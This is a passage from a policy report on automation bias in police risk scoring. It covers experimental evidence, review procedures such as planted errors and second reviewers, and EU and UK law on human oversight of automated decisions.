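| AI wrong: participant followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: participant right | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right: participant right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions: participant right | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think made them much better at catching errors, though still far worse than people who never saw the wrong advice. It did not improve their overall results, apparently because they made less use of good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) criticizes this approach for the same reason.

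On these figures, forcing helps overall only if the tool is wrong in more than about one case in five. This threshold is rough because chance could explain the small loss on good advice. Many police flags are wrong more often than that, but low ratings are usually right. Forcing may still be worthwhile for low ratings because a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary visit.

Asked whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave the forcing designs an average of 3.62 out of 5 and the others 3.78, which was not a significant difference. They did find the forcing designs more complex. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants disliked the forcing designs, but their ratings were closer than that suggests.

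Committing to an answer can also make people defend it. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists more readily accepted AI advice on prioritising patients when it matched their own judgement. An officer who has already rated a case "standard" may therefore accept a low score and dismiss a high one. The first judgement may also be biased. In *Bias is persistent*, 308 lay people applied an actuarial crime-risk scale to a written case, and irrelevant details affected their ratings. Ordering the case information by predictive value did not help.

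For a police force, the most useful result may be a record in every file of the officer's first grade, the tool's score and the final grade. The force can then see who changed their grade and later check whether the changes helped. Durham collected officers' forecasts while HART's were hidden from them. Recording the first grade takes about a minute, but officers may choose a cautious one if they expect someone to use it against them after a tragedy.

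### Rules for overrides

Requiring officers to give a written reason for overriding a tool is meant to discourage careless overrides and give supervisors something to check. But if officers have to write a reason only when they disagree, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Suppose a reason takes five minutes to write and an officer doubts four of the 20 scores she sees in a shift. Overriding those four would take her 20 minutes and leave four signed explanations that someone may later hold against her, whereas accepting them would require no explanation.

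*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreement too, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. That removes the imbalance, but people can write a reason without thinking much about it. In an experiment in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example by steering them to a worse and more expensive hotel. With no warning, they followed it 71.7% of the time. A warning they could dismiss cut this to 53.7%. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed the chatbot 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. With 30 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from writing, but it provides no evidence of one.

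A specific question is probably better than an empty text box. Asking what the officer knew that was not in the tool's data makes it harder to paste in a stock phrase and tests whether an override rests on new information. To save time, a force could ask for a reason for every override and for one in five agreements, chosen at random after the officer has decided. In the example, that means about seven reasons per shift instead of 20.

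VioGén uses another rule, which lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it. The rule's effect depends on how good the officers' changes are. Suppose that in the earlier 1,000 cases, officers raise the risk level in 30 unflagged cases, five of which are dangerous. If the rules also let them lower risk levels, they remove 60 flags, three of them from dangerous cases.

| Rule | Cases flagged | Dangerous cases flagged | Precision |
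|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 225 | 35 of 50 | 16% |
| Officers may only raise | 255 | 40 of 50 | 16% |
| Officers may raise or lower | 195 | 37 of 50 | 19% |

The one-way rule covers three more people in danger, but it also means responding to 57 cases that don't need it. That trade-off is reasonable if a flag leads to a patrol and a phone call. In Durham, where a wrong "high" could deny a suspect the chance to avoid prosecution, the same rule would have stopped officers from correcting the more damaging mistake.

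Spain's published figures don't show how much the rule helps. A force could also let officers lower a score if a second person agrees. If it keeps a rule that officers can only raise scores, it should at least let them record when they think a score is too high. Otherwise it can't tell whether officers who leave a score unchanged agree with it or are just following the rule.

### What the screen shows

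An explanation lists the facts that produced the score, so the officer can spot any that are wrong or out of date. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, and in the Dutch police experiment explanations did not clearly change officers' trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

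Explanations seem to help more when people can use them to check the answer. In the two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, participants looked for the shortest route through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced it further. But people can't check a forecast of violence on the spot, as they can the length of a route, so an explanation of a risk score is mainly useful for checking the facts behind it, such as whether a conviction belongs to the right person.

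In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of explanation, a chart showing possible ethnic bias in the AI. They asked 48 lay people to grant or deny parole to candidates based on real US criminal records, altered so that each criminal history appeared equally often for men and women and for black and white people. Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided alone, but only marginally less than when they had AI advice without it. The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so the charts did not describe a real model. The experiment suggests that a reminder about bias can make people fairer, but not that it helps them find a particular wrong score.

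The wording of the advice may matter more. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased system recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave a descriptive flag instead, their decisions stayed unbiased.

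A police screen could likewise show two earlier allegations of choking instead of a recommendation to grade the case "high". This fits Albright's finding that Kentucky judges responded to a recommendation even when the predicted risk was the same. But officers may also take less notice of a description than of a recommendation when the tool is right.

Forces could also show how uncertain a score is. A risk band alone doesn't show how close the result was, as with the Durham suspect whom HART forecast as low risk by 198 votes to 196. Instead, the screen could show that 32 of the last 200 people with this score (16%) suffered serious harm, with a margin of error from roughly 11% to 22%. Officers would need to understand that this range describes uncertainty about the group's average, not about the prediction for this woman.

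The evidence that this improves decisions is weak. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who saw a confidence message were no better at catching errors than those who saw only an explanation. A frequency is easy to display and less misleading than the word "high", but a force shouldn't expect it to reveal which scores are wrong.

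### Training and planted errors

The simplest training tells officers that automation bias exists and asks them to watch for it, but this probably isn't enough. *Forensic Clinicians' Understanding of Bias* reports a survey in which nearly everyone believed that introspection reduces bias, although researchers know that it doesn't. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias also has organisational causes, which an officer can't remove by being aware of them. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which interventions at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching did.

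Training on real failures is more promising. Officers could grade old cases alongside the tool's score, including some that the tool got badly wrong, and then learn what happened. This would give them the quick feedback they rarely get at work. The tool's score needs to be right in plenty of the cases too, or officers may just learn to distrust it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training with known errors but doesn't test it. A four-hour session for 1,000 officers would take 4,000 hours away from other duties.

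Planted cases apply the same idea to daily work. A force adds files with deliberate errors to the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. One file might attach another man's conviction to a suspect, and another might give a low score to a woman whose statement mentions choking. The fault in Allegheny County's child protection tool was an accidental test of this kind.

Planted cases also make errors less rare, which could help keep reviewers alert. The force should plant some correct scores as well, to find out how often reviewers reject good advice.

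Measuring a catch rate takes a fairly large number of planted errors. If a team catches 12 of 20, its true catch rate could be from about 39% to 78%. If it catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%. A force can therefore use planted cases to assess a whole unit but not to rank individual officers. It should put the planted cases in the specialists' desk queue, not the emergency system, and withdraw them before anyone sends a patrol.

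### Second reviewers and their workload

A second reviewer may catch what the first one missed. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments on this in *Does More Advice Help?* When participants always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they followed bad advice less but also rejected more good advice, whether the opinion came from another person or another AI. When they could choose when to ask for a person's opinion, they sometimes avoided rejecting more good advice.

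However, asking for help takes time that a rushed officer may not have, and the officer who most needs a second opinion may not realize it. A fixed rule is safer for serious cases. A force could send a case to a second reviewer whenever the officer and the tool disagree, along with a random sample of the cases where they agree.

The reviewer also has to form an independent view. If two people each miss 30% of errors independently, only 9% get past both. If the second person copies the first person's judgement half the time, nearly 20% do. A supervisor should therefore read the file before seeing the score or the officer's grade. In the US immigration agency, supervisors pushed decisions in the same direction as the tool, so a second signature alone is a weak safeguard. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studies how people oversee AI systems, stresses how hard it is to help reviewers who know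 that a system is usually right.

These safeguards don't work if reviewers have no time to read the files. A specialist with 20 files and an eight-hour shift has 24 minutes for each. If a new tool doubles the number of flags and the team doesn't grow, she has 12 minutes. In *Scoping, risk and commissioning* (2025), the College of Policing tells forces to budget for the people who use a tool's output and for acting on the extra cases it produces.

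A limit on files per reviewer would protect the time reviewers have for each file, but the force also has to decide what happens to the rest of the queue. Unread files should stay marked as unreviewed, and any protection already in place for the people concerned should continue. If the system counts unread files as approved at the end of the day, the limit does more harm than having none, because more files are approved without being read.

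Safeguards also take time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase people's mental load and harm their performance. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing functions can worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. If a police force adds a pop-up warning to every case, officers will probably stop reading it.

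### The files nobody flagged

Reviewers who read only flagged files can calculate a tool's precision but not its recall, because they don't learn how many dangerous cases it missed. In the 1,000-case example, the flagged files would look the same whether the 775 unflagged files held 15 dangerous cases or 150.

A force should count the attacks recorded in unflagged cases after a year, but this count comes too late for the victims and omits unreported violence. Reviewers can find danger earlier by reading a random sample of unflagged files and contacting some of the victims. If they read one in five of the 775 files, or 155, they should find about three of the 15 dangerous cases, provided they recognise the danger. Multiplying three by five gives an estimate of 15 missed cases. The tool flagged another 35 dangerous cases, so its estimated recall, the share of dangerous cases it flagged, is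 35 out of 50, or 70%.

With so few files, the estimate depends heavily on luck. The reviewers might find no dangerous cases or six, so their estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 30. With ten times as many files and the same sampling rate, they would expect to find 30 dangerous cases, and the estimate would usually fall between 100 and 200 (the true number is 150). A small force would have to combine several months of samples to get a more reliable estimate.

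The sample has to be random, because specialists who choose their own files will look where they already expect trouble. The batch should also include some flagged files, without the specialists knowing which they are, so that a low score doesn't reassure them. At 20 minutes a file, 155 files take about 52 hours. That is a lot of time for a busy unit to spend on mostly harmless cases, but nobody else is likely to find the harmful ones.

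### One domestic abuse call, step by step

Suppose a neighbour calls 999 about shouting and a woman crying. The force has a formula that uses police records to estimate the chance of violence within a year. It has no record of the couple, so the score is low. The control room tells the officers about any weapons or court orders, which they need to know for their own safety, but the system hides the score from them.

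At the flat, an officer speaks to the woman alone. She says her husband put his hands round her neck last month. The officer completes the DARA questions, grades the case high and notes the choking as her reason. The screen shows the tool's result only after she has done this. It says that about four in 100 similar calls led to violence, and that the score is based on there being no earlier calls or convictions. The officer can see that the formula did not take the choking into account. She keeps her grade, and the force immediately acts on the higher of her grade and the tool's.

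The next morning, a specialist supervisor reads the file with the score and grade hidden, records her own view, and then compares all three. She may lower the grade, which the attending officer could not have done alone.

| Stage | Safeguard | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| On the way | Facts without a recommendation | Online experiment with clinicians and lay people |
| At the flat | Officer's own grade before the score | Online volunteers judging meals: more errors caught, no overall gain |
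| Score appears | Explanation and frequency | No clear benefit on average; one small survey of Dutch police |
| Final grade | A reason either way; officer can only raise | Recommendation for reasons; Spain uses the one-way rule, but its effect is unclear |
| Next morning | Independent second review | Online experiments with mixed results |
| Each month | Planted errors and a sample of unflagged files | Statistical reasoning; the accidental test in Allegheny County |

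The Dutch survey was the only experiment behind this protocol that involved police officers, and they were asked where to intercept suspects. A force that adopted the protocol would still need to test it, for example by introducing it in half its districts first.

The hardest case for the protocol is a woman who is too frightened to mention the choking. If the officer grades the case standard and the formula gives the same grade, the file does not go to the supervisor. A specialist would see it only if it were among the one in five files checked at random. Better questioning at the flat would protect her more than anything shown on the screen.

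The protocol also takes staff time. If giving the first grade takes a minute, comparing the grades and recording a reason takes three, and a third of cases get a 20-minute second review, the average is about 11 minutes a case. For 40 calls a day, that is more than seven hours, or roughly one extra person every day of the week. Acting on the higher of the two grades could add much more work. In the Manchester test, officers and the records formula flagged similar numbers of calls. If the two sets of calls barely overlapped, the specialist unit would have nearly twice as many cases.

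## What does the law require of the human decision-maker?

The European Union and the United Kingdom both put special limits on significant decisions made by a computer alone. Suppose a tool rates a woman's case "low" and an officer accepts the rating with one click. It's doubtful whether the officer decided anything, but a force that counts the click as a human decision avoids most of those limits. Whether they apply therefore depends on how much the officer has to do before the decision is legally a human one.

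EU countries regulate police data through national laws based on *Directive (EU) 2016/680*, known as the Law Enforcement Directive. The EU's AI Act adds duties for those who build and use AI systems. The main UK rules are in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which Parliament amended in 2025, and the Equality Act 2010. Not all of these rules are in force yet.

| Rule | Status | Effect on the human role |
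|---|---|---|
| Directive, Article 11 | In force through national laws, due by May 2018 | Significant decisions by computer alone need legal authority and safeguards |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | Applies since 2 February 2025 | Bans some predictions of offending |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Apply from 2 December 2027 | People must be able to oversee high-risk tools effectively |
| Data Protection Act, sections 50A–50D | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 | Safeguards apply where no human is meaningfully involved |
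| Equality Act, section 149 | In force since April 2011 | Forces must consider for themselves whether a tool discriminates |

### Automated decisions under the Directive

Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them. Such processing includes profiling, which the Directive defines as automated processing that evaluates someone, for instance by predicting their behaviour. Both a random forest and a weighted questionnaire on a computer fit that definition, so this rule doesn't depend on whether a tool is AI.

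A national law can authorise such decisions if it contains appropriate safeguards, which must include the right to have a human intervene. Campaigners doubt that national laws protect people well enough. In its *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains that successive reforms gave police more powers without protecting rights.

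The Directive also bans profiling that discriminates against people on grounds such as ethnic origin or health, whether or not a human is involved. Police must, as far as possible, separate data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. An officer reviewing a score needs this distinction because a conviction deserves more weight than a colleague's suspicion. Durham's HART made the two hard to tell apart because it counted intelligence reports regardless of their reliability.

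The word "solely" in Article 11 is difficult to interpret. On a narrow reading, the article does not apply to a decision that an officer has signed, even if the officer never opened the file.

### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a similar argument about credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, the agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

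The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It accepted the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the court reasoned, the agency could avoid the rule by calling its score preparation. The customer would then find it hard to get an explanation, because the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates the score.

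The judgment relied on that factual finding about refusals, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The court didn't set a percentage at which a score becomes a decision. An overall agreement rate like VioGén's 95% would be the wrong figure to use, because a court would need to know what happens to people with each rating. If a tool rates 100 of 1,000 people as high risk, and officers reject 50 of those ratings but accept the other 950, they agree with the tool in 95% of cases, yet a high rating leads to action only half the time.

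SCHUFA interprets Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so it doesn't directly govern police use of data to prevent or investigate crime, which falls under the Directive. But the Directive uses the same phrase about solely automated processing and the same definition of profiling, and a police force could get around its rule in much the same way.

The parallel with SCHUFA has limits. The CJEU stressed that the case involved three parties (the agency, the bank and the customer), whereas a police force that calculates its own score can't say that someone else holds the explanation. The court also relied partly on the GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, which the Directive's right of access doesn't include. A court would probably still apply SCHUFA's main idea where officers follow a score almost automatically, but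 the judgment doesn't settle this.

The closest match to SCHUFA in policing is a score that one body produces and another uses, such as the VioGén result that police send to a judge. The judge who refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order cited both her score and her husband's lack of a criminal record, so her case alone doesn't show that the score decided the outcome. The comparison with SCHUFA would be much stronger if judges refused orders to nearly every woman with a low score.

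These requirements are harder to apply to people whom a ranking tool leaves off its list, because no officer sees their low scores. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking itself could count as the decision, but a court would first have to accept that being overlooked significantly affects someone. Being overlooked plainly can significantly affect a child who is being exploited, but the child is unlikely to learn about the ranking and challenge it.

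### Predictions the AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

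The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban does not cover all crime prediction. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban, but *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that they aren't binding and that each case needs its own assessment. The ban became enforceable in August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

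The exception depends on the order of events. If police find a man's fingerprints at a burglary and then use a tool to help assess whether he was involved, they already have facts linked to the crime. If a tool first picks out a man because of his age, address and associates, an officer who then reads his file can't easily rely on the exception, because there was no earlier assessment for the tool to support. This review may be good practice, but it doesn't clearly make the prediction lawful.

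Tools that predict reoffending are harder to classify. When police use one on a suspect in custody, they already have facts linking that person to a crime. But the tool predicts future crimes, while the exception covers assessments of a person's involvement in criminal activity for which there is already evidence. Previous convictions are objective facts, but using a tool to turn them into a prediction is still profiling. The Act must allow some of these tools, since its list of high-risk systems includes those that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling.

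The law can plausibly be read to require the officer to contribute something beyond the profile, such as an assessment of the evidence. If so, using an otherwise lawful high-risk tool could be prohibited when the officer merely approves its forecast. No court appears to have decided this.

The ban covers predictions that someone will offend, not that someone will become a victim. A prediction that a woman will be attacked is also a prediction about her partner, so the ban could also concern VioGén. However, VioGén scores a case only after police learn of an incident, so it is more likely to fall under the rules for high-risk systems, if it is an AI system at all.

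### The duty to make oversight effective

The Act's high-risk list includes AI systems that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers are those who develop a system, or have it developed, and supply it or put it into use under their own name. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of their "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

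Article 26 separately requires deployers, such as the police forces that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An untrained constable who needs a sergeant's permission to question a score would be unlikely to meet that standard.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act as first adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. Police may therefore use some existing tools for years before the duties apply to those tools.

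If VioGén is a high-risk AI system, Spain needs some justification for letting officers raise a score but not lower it, because under Article 14 overseers should be able to reverse an output. However, this duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so Spain could argue that the rule protects women from careless reductions in their risk scores. That argument would be weaker for a tool used to detain suspects.

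The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police where this would be disproportionate. The Act has no such rule for risk scores, even though a score is much harder to check than a photograph.

Laux and Ruschemeier identify a possible loophole. A provider can decide for itself that a system on the Act's high-risk list isn't high-risk, for instance because the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. They object that automation bias can let a tool determine a decision it was only supposed to support. Their objection is generally sound, but it matters less for police risk tools, because under the Act a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

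### Is a weighted questionnaire an "AI system"?

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply only to tools that meet its definition of an AI system. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A system doesn't have to keep learning once it is in use, so VioGén's fixed cut-off points don't exclude it.

Whether a tool counts as an AI system depends mostly on how people built it, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The definition covers systems that learned from data and those that reason from knowledge encoded by experts. It excludes software that only carries out rules "defined solely by natural persons".

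| How the developers set the points | Is it an AI system? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Experts chose them from experience | Probably not | The Commission treats some expert systems as AI |
| A regression calculated them from past cases | Unclear, probably not | The regression learned from data, but the method is old and simple |
| A random forest learned the scoring rule | Almost certainly | None of the exclusions clearly fits |

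The middle row is the hardest to classify. A regression fits weights to past cases with known outcomes, which seems to match the guidelines' description of supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples how inputs relate to outputs. But the European Commission excludes systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression". It's unclear whether this exclusion covers every tool built with a regression or only software that makes regressions run better.

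Another exclusion, quoted by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, covers basic data processing under fixed rules programmed by humans. It applies only if no stage involved "learning, reasoning or modelling". Using a statistical comparison of past cases to set the points in a questionnaire is modelling, even if the finished form only adds up numbers.

*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), criticises the Commission's reasons for these exclusions. Under the guidelines, many years of use is one sign that a system is only basic data processing. The ICCL rightly replies that a method's age should be irrelevant. A woman wrongly rated as low risk is in the same danger whether the formula dates from 1958 or last year.

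The guidelines also exclude systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Read literally, that could exclude complicated tools that perform hardly better than simple ones, like the machine-learning models in the study by Turner, Medina and Brown. A random forest shouldn't be exempt from the rules on human oversight because it performs poorly, and the Commission presumably didn't intend that.

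VioGén's status under the Act is uncertain because the Interior Ministry hasn't said exactly how staff calculated the weights. If they used ordinary regression, the guidelines probably put VioGén outside the Act. The EU's explicit rule on automation bias would then not apply, although Article 11 of the Directive still would.

### Who must act on automation bias, and how anyone could prove it

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to make people aware of automation bias. They argue that this duty is poorly matched to the causes of the bias, because the bias depends partly on things the provider doesn't control, such as how tired, busy or well trained the overseers are.

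The provider controls the screen and the instructions. It could build in reminders that the tool can be wrong, slow down the decision, simplify the task and record what each officer does. Laux and Ruschemeier take these ideas from efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in American courts. The police force controls workload, training and the choice of staff, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should share the duty, although Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

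This division matters less when the police build a tool themselves. A force that developed its own models, as Avon and Somerset did, would be both provider and deployer if it were in the EU. It would be responsible both for a misleading screen and for leaving an officer with 12 minutes per file.

Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will try to meet the duty just by giving notice, perhaps with a line in the manual saying that automation bias exists. They argue that this isn't enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. That is the better reading, but the Act explicitly requires only that people be able to stay aware of the bias, not that providers reduce it. Some of the most useful measures, such as giving officers fewer files, reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

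The opposite risk is that providers make people distrust their tools too much. Article 14 doesn't mention this distrust, known as algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU may have accepted more human error in order to keep people in charge. In domestic abuse work such errors could do serious harm, because an officer who wrongly rejects a "high" rating may leave a woman without protection.

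A breach would also be hard to prove. If an officer accepts a low score for a woman whose husband then attacks her, the officer may have relied on the score without thinking, or may have read everything and reached the same view. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one can rarely tell which from a single decision, and that running an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive.

They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions and the records. Time stamps could be especially useful. If an officer accepted the score 20 seconds after opening the case, without opening a statement that mentioned strangulation, that would be fairly strong evidence of inattention. Police should already have some of this evidence, because Article 25 of the Directive requires logs showing when someone consulted personal data and, as far as possible, who did so. However, a log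 showing that an officer opened a file doesn't prove that the officer read it.

Proof is harder still where people disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from recruitment in which a provider treats selection as fair if each group's success rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a firm invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The selection fails the provider's standard, but the employer may still judge it fair, and a court would apply discrimination law, not the provider's threshold. A police force that decides how many false alarms are acceptable has a similar problem.

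Compliance with the AI Act also does not settle the question in SCHUFA of whether a decision is automated. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still count as automated if the score in fact determines it, even if a trained officer knows about automation bias and has full authority to disagree.

### The British rules since February 2026

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions by police. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, and the data protection regulator (ICO) confirms in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* that all the Act's provisions affecting data protection law are now in force.

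Previously, police could take a significant decision by computer alone only if a law required or authorised it. They then had to tell the person in writing as soon as reasonably practicable, and the person had one month to respond under the *Data Protection Act 2018* as first enacted. The new rules remove the general ban, so a force may now take such a decision by computer alone if it informs the person and enables them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The fixed one-month period no longer applies, although ministers can add requirements about timing.

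The old restriction still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. These decisions can be fully automated only if the person has explicitly consented or a law requires or authorises the decision. The restriction covers much of the work described earlier. For example, DASH includes questions about the abuser's mental health, so a tool that used the answers would normally need a human meaningfully involved in any significant decision.

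A broad exemption also lets a force skip the safeguards where this is necessary to avoid prejudicing the prevention or investigation of crime, among other reasons. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The exemption is understandable when police are watching a dangerous man, since telling him about the decision would warn him. But if a conviction on his file belongs to someone else, he has no chance to point this out. His only protection is the officer who reconsiders the decision, and that officer may have seen the score before opening the file.

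Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can specify cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement, with Parliament's approval.

Under the regulator's guidance for police, the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, a reviewer must analyse the decision carefully and consider all the available input and output data, so a token review isn't enough. This could be demanding if the police hold dozens of intelligence reports on a suspect. But the guidance still uses the terms of the rule that Parliament replaced, so forces can't rely on it for the current procedure.

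The ICO also says that police rarely take adverse decisions by computer alone. That is true only if the officers who approve the scores give them more than a token review. An officer is meaningfully involved if she reads each file, forms a view and can depart from the score, even if she agrees with it 59 times out of 60. Signing off 60 flags in an hour without opening a file almost certainly doesn't qualify. An officer who can raise a score but not lower it is a mixed case, because she has real influence over low ratings but none over high ones.

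LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in the UK, distinguishes two legal roles for the reviewer. A review before a decision can stop the decision from being solely automated. Review can also be a compliance duty in its own right, in which case it must be timely, meaningful and competent. A force might need different people for the two roles, because an officer who has approved a score may be reluctant to admit a mistake when the suspect complains.

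British law may also give less help to victims than to suspects. A decision counts as significant only if its effect on the person is adverse, whereas the Directive also covers decisions that significantly affect someone in other ways. Charging a suspect because of a high score clearly has an adverse effect, but it's less obvious that leaving a woman without specialist help because of a low score does, even though the consequences may be worse. SCHUFA could help her argue that the score was the real decision, but the CJEU decided that case after Brexit, so British courts can take it into account without being bound by it.

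### Bridges and the equality duty

Human review doesn't relieve a police force of its duty to find out whether a tool discriminates. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (August 2020), the Court of Appeal ruled on live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued among other things that the force had breached the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

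The force pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The court held that this didn't satisfy the duty, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The force had never tried to find out, directly or through independent testing, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The judges understood why, but held that the force couldn't delegate its duty to a supplier.

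The force lost on this point because it hadn't done enough to find out whether the software was biased, though the court didn't find that it was. The court also criticised the legal framework for leaving officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

The reasoning applies even more strongly to risk scores, because an officer can compare a face with a photograph but can't tell by looking at a suspect whether a forecast of violence is correct. If checking a match by eye didn't satisfy the equality duty, reading a file before acting on a score is unlikely to. National police guidance on AI can help a force test its tools, but unlike the duty, it isn't binding.

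A force should therefore examine a tool's errors for each group, not just its average scores, and check what officers do with the results. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20% of harmless people in each of two ethnic groups. If officers remove half the wrong flags in one group but only a quarter in the other, the error rates become 10% and 15%. The human review has then introduced a disparity that would not show up in a test of the software alone.

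## Who checks the forces that use these tools?

A police force must find out for itself whether a tool discriminates. Most of the other safeguards also depend on the force, which decides whether to measure a tool's errors and how many files each reviewer has to read. If a force does any of this badly, someone outside it needs to notice and be able to act.

### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

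Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments place too much trust in the people who review algorithms' output. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight. According to his appendix, 20 restrict decisions made solely by computer, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven ask for meaningful human input. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can provide this oversight.

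Green thinks staff mostly can't spot an algorithm's bad predictions. In London, officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Agencies also usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, yet they then ask the same staff to identify its bad predictions.

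Green also objects that a promise of human review can make a poor tool look acceptable, which would matter even if reviewers were better at their job. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court should have examined its quality more closely.

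The reviewer is also convenient to blame when the system is wrong. After Detroit police arrested a black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said the technology hadn't failed. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the detectives, because they chose to put the system into use.

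Green would therefore make an agency justify a tool in writing before using it. He would ban some uses outright, including predictive policing. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the tool is accurate, fair and open to inspection. It would also have to test, first on volunteers and then on practitioners, whether people make better decisions with the tool. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council discusses each department's report in public before deciding.

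Green's argument about blame and false reassurance is convincing, but his claim that people can't oversee algorithms now looks too sweeping. He mentions the Allegheny County screeners, who caught many wrong scores, but he wrote before the Colorado trial, in which child protection teams seem to have made better decisions with a score than without one.

His proposal would also delay nearly every tool in this field. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion, as grading domestic abuse does, he would allow a tool only if it is trustworthy and research shows that it improves people's decisions. No published trial appears to have tested this with police officers grading real cases. In the meantime, officers would go on grading cases as they do now. In Manchester, their grades identified fewer than half as many cases of repeat violence as a formula based on police records did.

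### What no institution can know

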